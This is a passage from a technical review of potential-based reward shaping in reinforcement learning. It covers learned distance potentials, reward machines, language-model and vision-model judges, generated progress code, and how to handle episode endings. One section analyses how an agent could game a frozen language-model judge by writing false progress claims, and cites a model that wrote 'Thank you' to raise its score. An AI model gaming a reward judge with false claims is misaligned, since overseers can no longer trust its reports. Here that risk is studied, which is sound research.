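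An unsolvable position is infinitely far from the goal, but a potential must be finite. Yang and colleagues give the agent a reward of −d(s) − 1 when a move from position s makes the puzzle unsolvable, and no shaping reward afterwards. The penalty is 13 if the solution was 12 steps away and 3 if it was 2 steps away. No potential produces these rewards, because the same stuck position can arise from positions at different distances. Giving all unsolvable positions the same low potential would avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues also leave the discount factor γ out of the shaping reward, although they train with γ = 0.99. At a distance of 12, this adds a penalty of 0.12 per step, slightly more than the game's own penalty of 0.1.

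A *quasimetric* is a distance that can differ between the two directions but still obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct distance. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) describes how a network restricted to quasimetrics can learn the fewest steps needed to get from one state to another in a deterministic task, if the data cover the task well enough. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 1, the negative of this distance to the goal is V*, the ideal potential.

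That paper mentions planning and policy learning as uses for quasimetric networks, and *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one as the agent's value function. Nobody seems to have tested a learned quasimetric as a shaping potential. The gain from shaping might be small if the agent trains the quasimetric on the same experience as its critic.

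### Distance in a task automaton

Some tasks have stages that positions alone do not show. An agent that has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office needs to know whether it already has the coffee. A *reward machine* is an automaton that keeps track of this, moving between its states when certain events occur. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define the potential of a machine state u as

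Φ(u) = |U| − d_min(u, u_A),

where |U| is the number of machine states and d_min is the smallest number of transitions to the accepting state u_A, in which the task is complete.

Their agents detect events with unreliable sensors, so they can't be sure which state the machine is in. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, and 2 of the 108 squares have coffee. When the sensor fires, there is only a 65% chance that the agent has found coffee. The agent therefore keeps a probability for each machine state, and its potential is the average of Φ weighted by these probabilities. The policy receives the probabilities as input, so they are part of the agent's state, and the weighted average is still an ordinary potential.

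The distance counts every transition equally, however short or unlikely it is. The hand-written coffee machine has four states: "start", "has coffee", "done" and "failed". It includes a direct transition from "start" to "done" to cover the case where the coffee and the office share a square. This puts both "start" and "has coffee" one transition from "done", with a potential of 3, so fetching the coffee earns no more than standing still.

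The formula also gives the accepting state a potential of 4, although invariance requires zero. At γ = 0.99, completing the task from "has coffee" then earns 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96 in shaping reward, nearly doubling the task's reward of 1. The failed state has a potential of minus infinity, which Parac and colleagues replace with a large but finite negative number. If that number were −1,000, a sensor reading that raised the probability of failure by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the agent's shaping reward by about 1, which is as large as the task's reward.

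Parac and colleagues trained PPO agents on the coffee task with and without shaping, while also learning the reward machine from experience. Both versions reached similar performance, but the shaped agents learned faster and scored slightly higher. They attribute the gain to the rewards for partial progress. This explanation can hold only if the learned machines lacked the direct transition, and the extra reward for finishing could also explain the gain.

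## Potentials built from language-model and vision-language-model judgments

A language model's training data usually cover common tasks, such as opening a drawer or washing a cup, so the model can judge progress toward a goal that the agent has never reached. Designers have turned these judgments into potentials by asking the model to make comparisons, give a position on a list of milestones, or write a program.

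| What the designer asks for | What the model works from | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two images is closer to the goal | Camera images and a one-sentence goal | Thousands per training run |
| Which milestone an attempt has reached | The text of the attempt and a list of milestones | One for each step |
| A program that computes progress | A description of the state variables | About one per task |

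In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko cite a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues in which reward models fitted to a language model's preferences worked best in complex environments. Asking the model directly for a number seems simpler than the methods above, but in that comparison such numbers missed the finer distinctions in these environments.

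### Fitting a score to comparisons

Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, needs only a camera view and a goal such as "Open a drawer." The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without guidance. Then, every 4,000 steps, the method draws 20 random pairs from the images collected so far. It prompts a vision-language model to describe what the images in each pair have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, and to choose the one closer to the goal or report no difference. Over a million training steps, this takes about 5,000 queries.

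A separate network learns to give each image a score r that agrees with the answers. It assumes that the model prefers image i to image j with probability

exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many rating systems for games. The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the task's reward of 1. After each round of questions, the method recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer with the new scores.

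The comparisons show which image is better, but not by how much. The gap between two images' potentials depends on how consistent the model's answers are, and less consistent answers produce a flatter potential. If the model prefers one image to another 90% of the time, the fitted scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, and if they are centered on zero, the potentials are 0.675 and 0.225. If the model prefers the better image only 60% of the time, the potentials are about 0.50 and 0.40.

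The formula also does not determine the overall level of r, because adding a constant to every score changes the potentials but none of the probabilities. In the 90% example, adding 4 to both scores moves the potentials to 0.89 and 0.85, shrinking their difference from 0.45 to 0.04. A designer should therefore check the range of Φ as well as the accuracy of the comparisons.

### Label accuracy on seven robot tasks

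Müller and Kudenko tested VLM-PBRS with SAC on four tasks from Meta-World, where a simulated arm handles an object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, where the images also contain many irrelevant objects. The agent received a reward of 1 for every step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. They chose vision-language models that fit on a single graphics card, using Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for Franka Kitchen.

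To measure accuracy, they took 100 images per task from expert runs and asked about every pair in both orders. A model that always chose the second image would be right 49.5% of the time. (The figure is just under half because 100 of the 10,000 questions compare an image with itself.)

| Task | Label accuracy (%) | Answers that chose the second image (%) | VLM-PBRS compared with no shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
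| Button-press | 59.4 | 80.9 | Faster |
| Window-open | 54.7 | 93.6 | Faster |
| Door-open | 48.5 | 88.6 | Slightly better |
| Drawer-open | 47.7 | 93.4 | Slightly better |
| Microwave | 75.3 | 39.5 | Faster, but some runs unreliable |
| Top burner | 70.2 | 40.8 | Faster, but some runs unreliable |
| Light switch | 60.4 | 55.9 | Faster, but some runs unreliable |

On button-press, VLM-PBRS even learned faster than an agent with a hand-designed dense reward. But unshaped runs tended either to find the goal by chance and learn quickly, or never to find it. Each method had only five runs per task, so one lucky run could move an average by as much as a fifth of the best possible return.

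Accuracy does not predict the gain across the two environments. The kitchen labels were generally more accurate, but learning was slower there, probably because the tasks are harder to explore. Accuracy measured on expert images may also be a poor estimate of accuracy during training, when the model mostly compares images from an agent that has not yet learned the task.

Ovis2 strongly favoured the second image in all four Meta-World tasks. Because the order of each pair is random, answers based only on position favour no image on average, but they dilute the answers that depend on content. If the better image won 54.7% of all comparisons, as on window-open, the fitted potentials of the two images would differ by only about 0.04. Asking about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory answers would remove most of the dilution, but would double the number of calls.

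Müller and Kudenko also tried a loss function designed for noisy labels, but found no improvement. Results were similar with 10, 20 or 40 questions per round, but five was clearly too few.

### Gains from wrong labels

In a further test on door-open, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the correct answer and flipped it with a fixed probability. They trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. Labels that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning, and more accurate labels helped more. Agents with mostly wrong labels at first did worse than the unshaped agents, since the potential led them away from the goal. But by the end of training, all the shaped agents, including those whose labels were always wrong, did better than the unshaped ones.

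Part of the gain in this test therefore does not depend on the content of the judgments. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping makes exploration more efficient even when it is misleading. Their potential could have this effect because it is always positive before the episode ends. An agent that has not found the goal learns values near −Φ, or about −0.45 in a middling state, while a new network predicts roughly zero for actions it has not tried, so untried actions look better than tried ones whatever the labels were.

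A difference in replay buffer size may also explain some of the gains. The agents with VLM-PBRS kept only their latest 200,000 transitions for replay, while the unshaped agents and those with the dense reward kept up to 1,000,000. This difference could have helped or hurt, and it affects the results on all seven tasks. The small gains on door-open and drawer-open, where the model's labels were no better than guessing, would be expected if something other than the labels improved performance.

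### Placing an attempt on a list of milestones

Images are less useful for agents that act through text. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied two text environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). Their potential function measures how much of the task an agent has completed.

For each task, a language model receives the instructions and one successful expert attempt. It writes 4 to 10 intermediate milestones and gives each a number between 0 (not started) and 1 (complete). In one example, finding a cup scores 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. A second call at each step identifies the milestone the agent has reached, without including the expert attempt. With γ = 0.99, picking up the cup after finding it earns 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.10, or about 0.15, and a step that makes no progress while the agent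 holds the cup earns −0.0025.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models without further training. When asked which of two attempts had made more progress, the models were right 92.5% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. They chose the right milestone 74.7% of the time, while guessing would score 20% in ALFWorld and 15% in ScienceWorld. These scores are much higher than those for robot images, but the comparisons were also easier. In ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues removed pairs whose progress differed by 12 percentage points or less. The model they later used for training, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose the right milestone 86.7% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

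A score based on progress so far can differ from the value of a state. An agent holding the cup gets the same score with 25 actions left as with 3, although its chances of finishing differ greatly. It also keeps its score after a mistake that makes the task impossible, unless the mistake undoes a milestone. Exact shaping would leave the optimal policy unchanged despite this mismatch, but Zhao and colleagues use the potential in a way that lacks this guarantee.

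### A frozen judge in place of the critic

Zhao and colleagues score each action by summing the shaped rewards from that step on, with ρ as an extra discount on top of γ. Each shaped reward is a TD error with the language model's score in place of the critic's prediction, so the sum is GAE with ρ as λ. They used γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, common PPO settings for γ and λ, on every task and did not test other values.

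Because ρ is below 1, the intermediate potentials don't fully cancel. The judge stays frozen throughout training, so, unlike in PPO, no critic learns to correct what remains. Zhao and colleagues therefore say their method does not preserve the optimal policy. They want the score to favor early, lasting progress, even between two attempts with the same outcome.

They compared the method with GRPO on three small language models, using eight attempts per task and three training runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

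| Model in training | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, milestones | ScienceWorld, GRPO | ScienceWorld, milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

The gains range from 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied, and with 134 test games in ALFWorld, a single run's success rate has a standard error of about 4 points. The improvement is still probably real, because all six settings showed gains. That would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time if the settings were independent, though they share a judge and test sets.

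It is less clear that the milestones caused it. GRPO gave every action in an attempt the same credit, while the new method scored actions separately and discounted the outcome by γρ, or 0.94, per step. The reward for success was 10, so a success added 10 to the score of the last action, 5.4 to an action ten steps earlier and 1.7 to the first of 30 actions. The potentials together can change an action's score by at most 1, so most of the differences in credit within a successful attempt come from the discounted outcome, which would favour late actions and short attempts even if every potential were zero. Running the method with zero potentials would isolate the milestones' contribution, but Zhao and colleagues did not run this or any other ablation.

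The milestones can matter more when all eight attempts fail. GRPO then provides no learning signal, while the judge can still distinguish an attempt in which the agent found the cup from one in which it wandered around. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 10.9% of the ALFWorld test games. If every training task had that same success rate, about 40% of groups would consist entirely of failures. The share would be higher if some tasks were harder than others. The method may help in these groups in particular, but it also uses an expert attempt for each task and the judgments of a much larger model, which GRPO does not.

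### When the judge reads the agent's own text

The context that Zhao and colleagues give the judge can include the agent's reasoning and notes. The agent can therefore write something that raises its score without changing anything in the environment, a risk that distances and program outputs do not have. For example, it might write that it has already washed the cup when it has not. If the judge treats this as true, it will place the attempt at a later milestone, and may keep doing so for as long as the claim stays in the context.

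Whether the agent gains from this depends on how the trainer adds up the rewards. Suppose γ = 0.99, a false claim raises the potential by 0.3 at every later step, and the attempt ends 20 steps after the claim. The table shows how much this adds to the score of the action that made the claim.

| Extra discount on later shaped rewards | Final potential set to zero | Final potential kept |
|---|---|---|
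| None (ρ = 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| ρ = 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Next reward only (ρ = 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With complete returns and a final potential of zero, later shaping rewards cancel everything the agent gained from the claim. The theorem applies even though the judge is wrong, because the agent's text is part of the state and Φ can be any function of the state. The same cancellation occurs in GRPO when the shaping is exact. Training therefore does not push the agent to make more claims, but the claim still makes the potential less useful because the judge can no longer reward the agent for actually washing the cup.

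With ρ = 0.95, part of the gain remains even if the final potential is zero. Zhao and colleagues also keep the judged potential at the end of failed attempts, so the claim would add 0.26 in their setup. A success at the same distance would add 3.1, so the agent would still gain more by solving the task. But in a group where every attempt fails, a false claim could be the largest difference between attempts, and standardisation would then turn it into an advantage of ordinary size. Unlike a frozen judge, a PPO critic that saw the same text could learn to cancel the claim's effect.

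Cancellation also does not help if the judge decides whether the task succeeded, because a persuasive claim then changes the task reward itself, and no shaping term subtracts that change. The two text environments avoid this problem because the simulator determines success.

As a precaution, Zhao and colleagues tell the judge in its prompt not to credit progress that has not happened, and each milestone must describe something verifiable from the context. However, they report no check of whether the judge stayed accurate as the agents trained. The risk is real, since the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on step ratings ended up writing "Thank you" to get a high score. The most direct safeguard is to show the judge only the agent's actions and the environment's responses, without the agent's commentary, though the judge would then lose any useful information found only in that commentary.

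### Progress functions written as code

A program that scores states from the simulator's variables isn't affected by text, always gives the same state the same score, and takes almost no compute to run. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to write such a program for each robot task. The prompt describes the task and the state variables. GPT-4o returns a list of subtasks such as "Grasp object", a function that identifies the current subtask from the state, and a function that computes overall progress. For a task with three subtasks, progress might be the number of finished subtasks plus the completed fraction of the current one, all divided by three.

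The agent's reward is the shaping term from this progress function plus a bonus for success. The agent also receives the name of the current subtask, converted into numbers, as an extra input. Zhang and colleagues used SAC and PPO on tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill, another robot simulator, with five runs each. On two hard tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, their agents succeeded nearly every time. Every baseline succeeded less than 15% of the time, including one with an expert-written dense reward and one with a complete reward function written by a language model.

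Two further tests suggest that the progress function accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the subtask names to the expert-written reward made little difference to performance. Agents that received the shaping reward without the names learned more slowly but still beat those with the generated reward function. However, Zhang and colleagues did not compare their agents with any trained on the success bonus alone, so it is unclear how much shaping added to the original task reward.

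They also cite Wiewiora's equivalence as a guarantee of efficient convergence, but that result covers tabular methods and their agents use neural networks. Their PPO agents had an unusually low discount factor of 0.8, which makes the shaping reward negative for most steps that make real progress. Moving from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a reward of 0.8 × 0.55 − 0.50 = −0.06, and standing still at 0.50 gives −0.10. Progress is still rewarded more than standing still, but the reward is positive only if a step increases progress by more than a quarter of its current value.

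The most informative test for shaping kept the same progress function but rewarded the agent at every step with the progress value itself instead of the change in progress. The agent's success rate rose and then fell while its total reward kept rising, as one would expect if it learned to stay in states that looked nearly finished. At γ = 0.99, staying at a progress of 0.9 forever gives a discounted return of 90, so an agent whose episode ends on success would need a bonus of about 90 to prefer finishing.

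Müller and Kudenko made a similar comparison with image preferences, testing VLM-PBRS against RL-VLM-F, which added the fitted score itself to the task reward. RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on window-open and microwave but interfered with learning on button-press, top burner and light switch. Both sets of agents had the same kind of labels and the same size of replay buffer, so this comparison is better evidence for using differences in the score than the comparison with unshaped agents is.

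Progress code can also guide exploration without serving as a potential. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) divides the progress values into bins and gives the agent a bonus proportional to 1/√n for reaching a bin it has visited n times. The bonus falls to a tenth by the 100th visit, so the agent gains less from returning to the same bin. But no later penalty cancels the bonus, so it can change the best policy while it lasts.

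Sarukkai and colleagues tested this with PPO on 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. Average success was 59%, slightly above Eureka, a method that searches over complete reward functions written by a language model. Their method required training runs with only 4 progress functions per task, while Eureka required runs with 80 reward functions. They also found that using progress directly as the reward worked less well. Zhang and colleagues did not include the visit bonus in their comparisons, so it is still unclear whether the same code works better as a potential or as a guide to unfamiliar states.

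### Generated rewards that are not potential differences

Many systems ask the language model for a complete reward function without restricting its form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when Claude Haiku 4.5 writes such functions for PPO agents. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. At γ = 0.99, collecting 0.02 at every step forever would be worth 2, more than the success reward of 1. Exact potential-based shaping would not have made circling worth more than reaching the goal.

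Other functions contain errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that represent the agent's actions. Generated progress code can contain the same kind of error, though exact shaping would keep such an error from changing the best policy.

Wang and colleagues then let the language model revise each function up to three times. After a short training run, they gave it the results and warnings about likely faults. The table shows success rates, in percent, over ten runs.

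| Task | No shaping | First generated reward | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 |

Generated rewards helped most where the agent rarely succeeded without shaping and the task had clear stages. On LavaGap and FourRooms, they did worse than no shaping even after revision. Wang and colleagues did not test the same guidance in the form of potentials, so these results don't show whether the form of the reward or the quality of the guidance caused the poor performance.

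The gains from revision also shrank under a stricter comparison. For the results in the table, the language models had received warnings about common mistakes only when writing the revised functions. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a complete description of the environment and the same general warnings for both versions. Across three language models and two tasks, revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. With the fuller prompt, none of the accepted functions used an undocumented variable or an invalid action. A precise description of the state variables may therefore prevent many errors before training, and should do the same when the designer asks for a progress function.

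Generated code also adds variation that training seeds don't capture. Wang and colleagues trained agents on DoorKey-8×8 with every combination of five generated functions and five training seeds. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance in success, with an interval from 66% to 100%. Agents trained with the same program share its mistakes, so tests of a generated potential should use newly generated code for each run.

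## Setting the potential at episode ends and choosing its scale and offset

A trained network or language model scores any state, including the one where an episode ends, and that final score is rarely zero. For shaping to be exact, the designer must sometimes replace the final score with zero and sometimes keep it. The designer makes this decision before choosing the scale and offset, because an offset changes the rewards at episode ends far more than the rewards at earlier steps.

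### Terminal states get zero potential

If the last potential is not zero, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) stays in the shaped return of an N-step episode, so part of the return depends on where the episode ended. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse ending has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

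Setting Φ(s_N) to zero makes the last shaping reward −Φ(s_(N−1)), which after discounting cancels the γ^(N−1)Φ(s_(N−1)) left in the return by the earlier shaping rewards. Grześ proposed in his doctoral thesis, and later corrected, the alternative of giving no shaping reward on the last step. That leaves the term in the return, where it depends on the agent's actions because they determine the second-to-last state just as they determine the last. A state that ends one episode can keep its ordinary potential in another episode that passes through it.

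The potential must be zero when an episode ends in failure, as well as when it ends in success. Designers can easily miss this because a potential based on distance to the goal is already zero at the goal, and because a network can score a failure almost as highly as a success, as when a robot drops an object just short of its target. Suppose the corridor has a trapdoor beside state 0 that ends the episode without reward, and a learned potential assigns that ending 0.95. If the designer sets only the goal's potential to zero, falling in adds 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the return, while walking to the goal adds 0.81. Both routes subtract the same Φ(s₀), so the best policy is to fall in.

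In a longer task, a much lower score can make failure worth more than success. If success takes 100 steps at γ = 0.99, it is worth about 0.37 at the start, so an immediate failure with a higher score is worth more.

Bahrpeyma points out that a learned potential will not reach zero at terminal states by itself, so the designer has to set it to zero there. In code, this means multiplying Φ(s') by zero whenever the environment reports a terminal state, regardless of why the episode ended.

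*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) instead keeps the potentials of terminal states, noting that setting them to zero gives every attempt that misses the goal the same return. Xu and colleagues raised the same objection, calling the problem "potential collapse", but those attempts also have the same return in the original task. A designer who wants near misses to count for more can add that preference to the task reward, where it is easy to compare with the reward for success.

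### Time limits follow a different rule

Many episodes end because of a time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, and nothing that happens afterwards matters. More often, designers stop episodes only to reset the environment and give the agent more varied experience.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should not bootstrap from the last state, and its input should include the time left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a safe state from which the agent can jump into a trap. The jump earns a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap gives −1. The best policy is to wait and jump on the final step, which an agent cannot learn if it doesn't observe the time left. If the limit exists only for training, the agent should bootstrap from the last state as though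 the episode had continued.

The right potential depends on which of these the agent does. The critic trained on shaped rewards predicts V − Φ, so when the agent bootstraps at the limit, its target is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] = r + γV(s') − Φ(s).

When the agent bootstraps from s', the Φ(s') in the shaping term cancels the one in the value estimate, provided the shaping term still includes it. Without bootstrapping, nothing cancels Φ(s'), so it has to be zero.

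Suppose the agent reaches the limit just after stepping from state 1 to state 2, and the potential is the imperfect one, with values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. A well-trained critic predicts 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for state 2. The table gives the learning target for each of the four combinations.

| At the time limit | Potential kept | Potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bootstraps | 0.30, correct | −0.51, too low by γΦ(s') |
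| Agent does not bootstrap | 0.21, too high by γΦ(s') | −0.60, correct |

Here γΦ(s') is 0.81, so either mismatch is as large as the task's value from state 0. If the potential is negative, both errors change sign, and bootstrapping with a zeroed potential rewards the agent when its episode is cut off in a bad state.

These errors also spread to other transitions. If an agent stays in a state with potential 0.9 and reaches the time limit every 200 steps, bootstrapping at the limit with the potential set to zero lowers that state's learned value by about 0.45 at γ = 0.99. Only one target in 200 uses the wrong potential, but bootstrapping carries its error back to the value estimates for earlier steps.

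In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko advise setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, including at a time limit. The advice goes back to Grześ, who counts any state where a trajectory stops as terminal. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that cutting an episode after H steps otherwise leaves the term γ^H Φ(s_H) in the return, and this term depends on the policy. The advice is correct for an agent that evaluates its actions only by the rewards before the cut. An agent that bootstraps already removes the term through its critic, so setting the potential to zero subtracts it a second time.

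The leftover is discounted much less for actions near the end of an episode than for those at the start. With a limit of 324 steps, Khabibullaev and Dandekar bound it at γ^324 times the largest potential when measured from the start of the episode, which is 3.9% of that potential at γ = 0.99. For an action one step before the limit, the bound is 99%.

A common mistake is to treat a limit that exists only in training as a real ending. This removes γV(s') from the target even without shaping. Keeping the potential at s' puts γΦ(s') in its place, which gives 0.21 in the example instead of the correct 0.30, while setting the potential to zero gives −0.60. A good potential therefore hides much of the error, but it is better to fix the bootstrapping.

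The distinction matters even without shaping. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO to control the one-legged Hopper robot in episodes of 200 steps. When PPO bootstrapped at the time limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the limit was part of the task and the agent could see the time left, the robot learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the end.

They also ran Q-learning with a replay buffer on a grid, 30 times per setting. Performance worsened quickly as the buffer grew when the agent did not bootstrap at the time limit, but buffer size made almost no difference when it did. They did not test a potential, so the four-way rule for shaping rests on the derivation above.

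In both Φ(s') and V(s'), s' must be the last state the agent reached. Some environments reset automatically and return the first state of the next episode instead. Using that state would reward the agent for a transition it never made.

### A range for the potential

Müller and Kudenko mainly ask which potentials guide the first updates correctly. Suppose every action starts with the same value, Q_init. After an action's first try, its target is its shaped reward plus γQ_init, so its value rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init. They want the value to rise for steps to higher potentials and for reaching the goal, but not for standing still, moving to lower potentials or ending in failure.

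At an ending, the shaping reward is −Φ(s). Let r_goal be the reward for reaching the goal and r_step the reward for any other step. The two conditions on endings then give

r_step − (1 − γ)Q_init < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q_init.

In the corridor, with starting values of zero, the potential should lie between 0 and 1. The imperfect potential does, but the doubled version is 1.8 in state 2. Entering the goal from state 2 then gives a shaped reward of −0.8, so the agent's first success lowers the value of the action that achieved it.

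Even V* can be an awkward potential when Q-values start at zero. Every optimal action earns a shaped reward of zero, so the Q-table doesn't change when the agent finds one. On a 25 × 25 grid with this potential, Müller and Kudenko's Q-learner still converged quickly from zero but took longer to become stable. From starting values of −1 or 1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps. They report the best result for a starting value of 0.01, although their own condition requires a value slightly below zero.

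When a task rewards only success, a sensible first choice of the scale c puts the largest non-terminal potential a little below the success reward. This also avoids the very large potentials that dominate standardised advantages or magnify a critic's fitting errors. Some tasks allow no such choice. For example, if every step, including the step into the goal, gives a reward of −1, then r_goal equals r_step and no potential satisfies both bounds.

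### What an offset does to endings

Adding a constant to the potential seems harmless, since it leaves every difference between states unchanged. But the shaping term multiplies one of its two potentials by γ, and terminal states have to stay at zero. Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential, which raises the reward of each ordinary step by b and the reward of each final step by b/(1 − γ). They choose

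b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r_step,

so that the offset cancels both the step reward and the starting value during ordinary steps.

At γ = 0.99, b = 1 shifts the potential by −100. This adds 1 to the reward for every ordinary step and 100 to the reward for the step that ends an episode. An agent that never finishes would receive the extra 1 forever, which also has a discounted total of 100, so the shift favours no policy in the long run. But if the agent's value estimates start near zero, they don't yet include these future rewards, so the shift initially favours ending the episode.

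Bahrpeyma concludes that an offset in an episodic task changes the incentive to terminate. This is true of the immediate rewards but not of the complete return, which the offset changes by the same amount however the episode ends.

Müller and Kudenko first tested the formula on a grid with tabular Q-learning, γ = 0.95 and five runs per setting. They used a perfect potential, based on the number of steps to the goal. When only the goal paid a reward, they tried initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1, and for each, only the matching offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

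When every step had a reward of −1, some runs with the matching offset learned very quickly and others did not learn at all. With starting values of zero, this offset shifts the potential by −20, which adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at the time limit, so agents received the same bonus when they were cut off in an arbitrary square, and some kept returning to that square. If the limit was used only for training, keeping the potential at the cutoff and bootstrapping would have removed this bonus.

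The table shows which offsets worked for the DQN agents they trained on Mountain Car and Cart Pole, with γ = 0.99.

| Task | Reward per step | Offset the formula suggests | Offsets that worked | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −1 | b = 1 | 0 and 1, with 1 best | Reaching the goal |
| Cart Pole | 1 | b = −1 | 0 and below | Dropping the pole or leaving the track |

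The last column suggests why. In Mountain Car, b = 1 makes endings look attractive, but the only early ending is success, and the trapping seen on the grid did not appear. In Cart Pole, a positive b rewards the agent for dropping the pole, and performance stayed close to zero. A negative offset to the potential is therefore safest when success is the only way to end an episode, and a positive offset is safest when every ending is a failure. If a task has both kinds of ending, it seems better to start within the bounds and without an offset.

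The straight-line potential in the lava task makes ending the episode attractive even without a deliberate offset. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that, halfway to the goal, a forward step earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while stepping into lava earns 0.5.

A large offset also magnifies mistakes at time limits. In the earlier example, where a state reaches the time limit every 200 steps, bootstrapping with the potential set to zero lowered the learned value by 0.45. With a potential of −100, the same mistake raises it by about 50.

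### Adding a constant to every reward

Some designers add a constant to the reward without mentioning potentials. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding b to every reward in a task that never ends shifts all optimal values by b/(1 − γ). If a network's value estimates start near zero, a negative constant makes untried actions look better than they are, which encourages exploration. A positive constant makes them look worse, which can help when an agent learns from logged data and should avoid actions the data don't cover.

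Their experiments support both uses. DQN with 0.5 subtracted from every reward explored better than plain DQN on Mountain Car and four grid-navigation tasks, with ten runs each. In tests with logged data, adding a positive constant to the rewards improved two existing methods, while adding a negative one made them worse. They found that a popular novelty bonus hurt DQN because it starts positive everywhere and so acts like a positive constant. Shifting the bonus below zero made it helpful.

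Müller and Kudenko observe that this reward shift is shaping with a constant potential of b/(γ − 1), except that it doesn't set the potential to zero at terminal states. To match shaping exactly, the final step would have to receive b/(1 − γ) instead of b.

The omission can change the best policy in the corridor with the trapdoor. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward makes walking to the goal worth 0.81 − 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −0.545, while falling through the trapdoor is worth −0.5. Adding 0.2 to every reward instead makes wandering forever worth 2 and reaching the goal worth 1.35, so the agent never finishes. With the exact final reward, the goal remains the best choice in both cases.

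### When small progress earns a negative reward

With a positive potential, a step that raises Φ by δ earns γ(Φ + δ) − Φ, which is negative whenever

δ < Φ(1 − γ)/γ.

At Φ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a step must raise the potential by more than about 0.009 to earn a positive shaping reward. If the potential rises from 0 to 1 in 200 equal steps of 0.005, every step in the second half earns a negative shaping reward. With a negative potential, small steps backwards earn a positive shaping reward.

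Progress still earns γδ more than staying in place, so an agent that has tried both can tell them apart. But if untried actions still have a value of zero, they can look better than a small step forward, and the agent may abandon good actions until it has tried everything else.

Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by making the potential grow exponentially, as 32^p, where p is progress on a scale from 0 to 1. A step forward then earns a positive reward whenever it raises p by more than −ln γ/ln 32 (0.003 at γ = 0.99), whatever the current value of p. The drawback is that most of the increase comes near the end, so early progress earns little. If the potential is rescaled to a maximum of 1, it is 0.03 at the start and only 0.18 halfway through.

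Leaving γ out of the shaping term can make a misleading potential permanently harmful because, as in the corridor, it effectively rewards the agent for staying in high-potential states. The version without γ seems simpler, since all progress earns a positive reward and standing still earns nothing.

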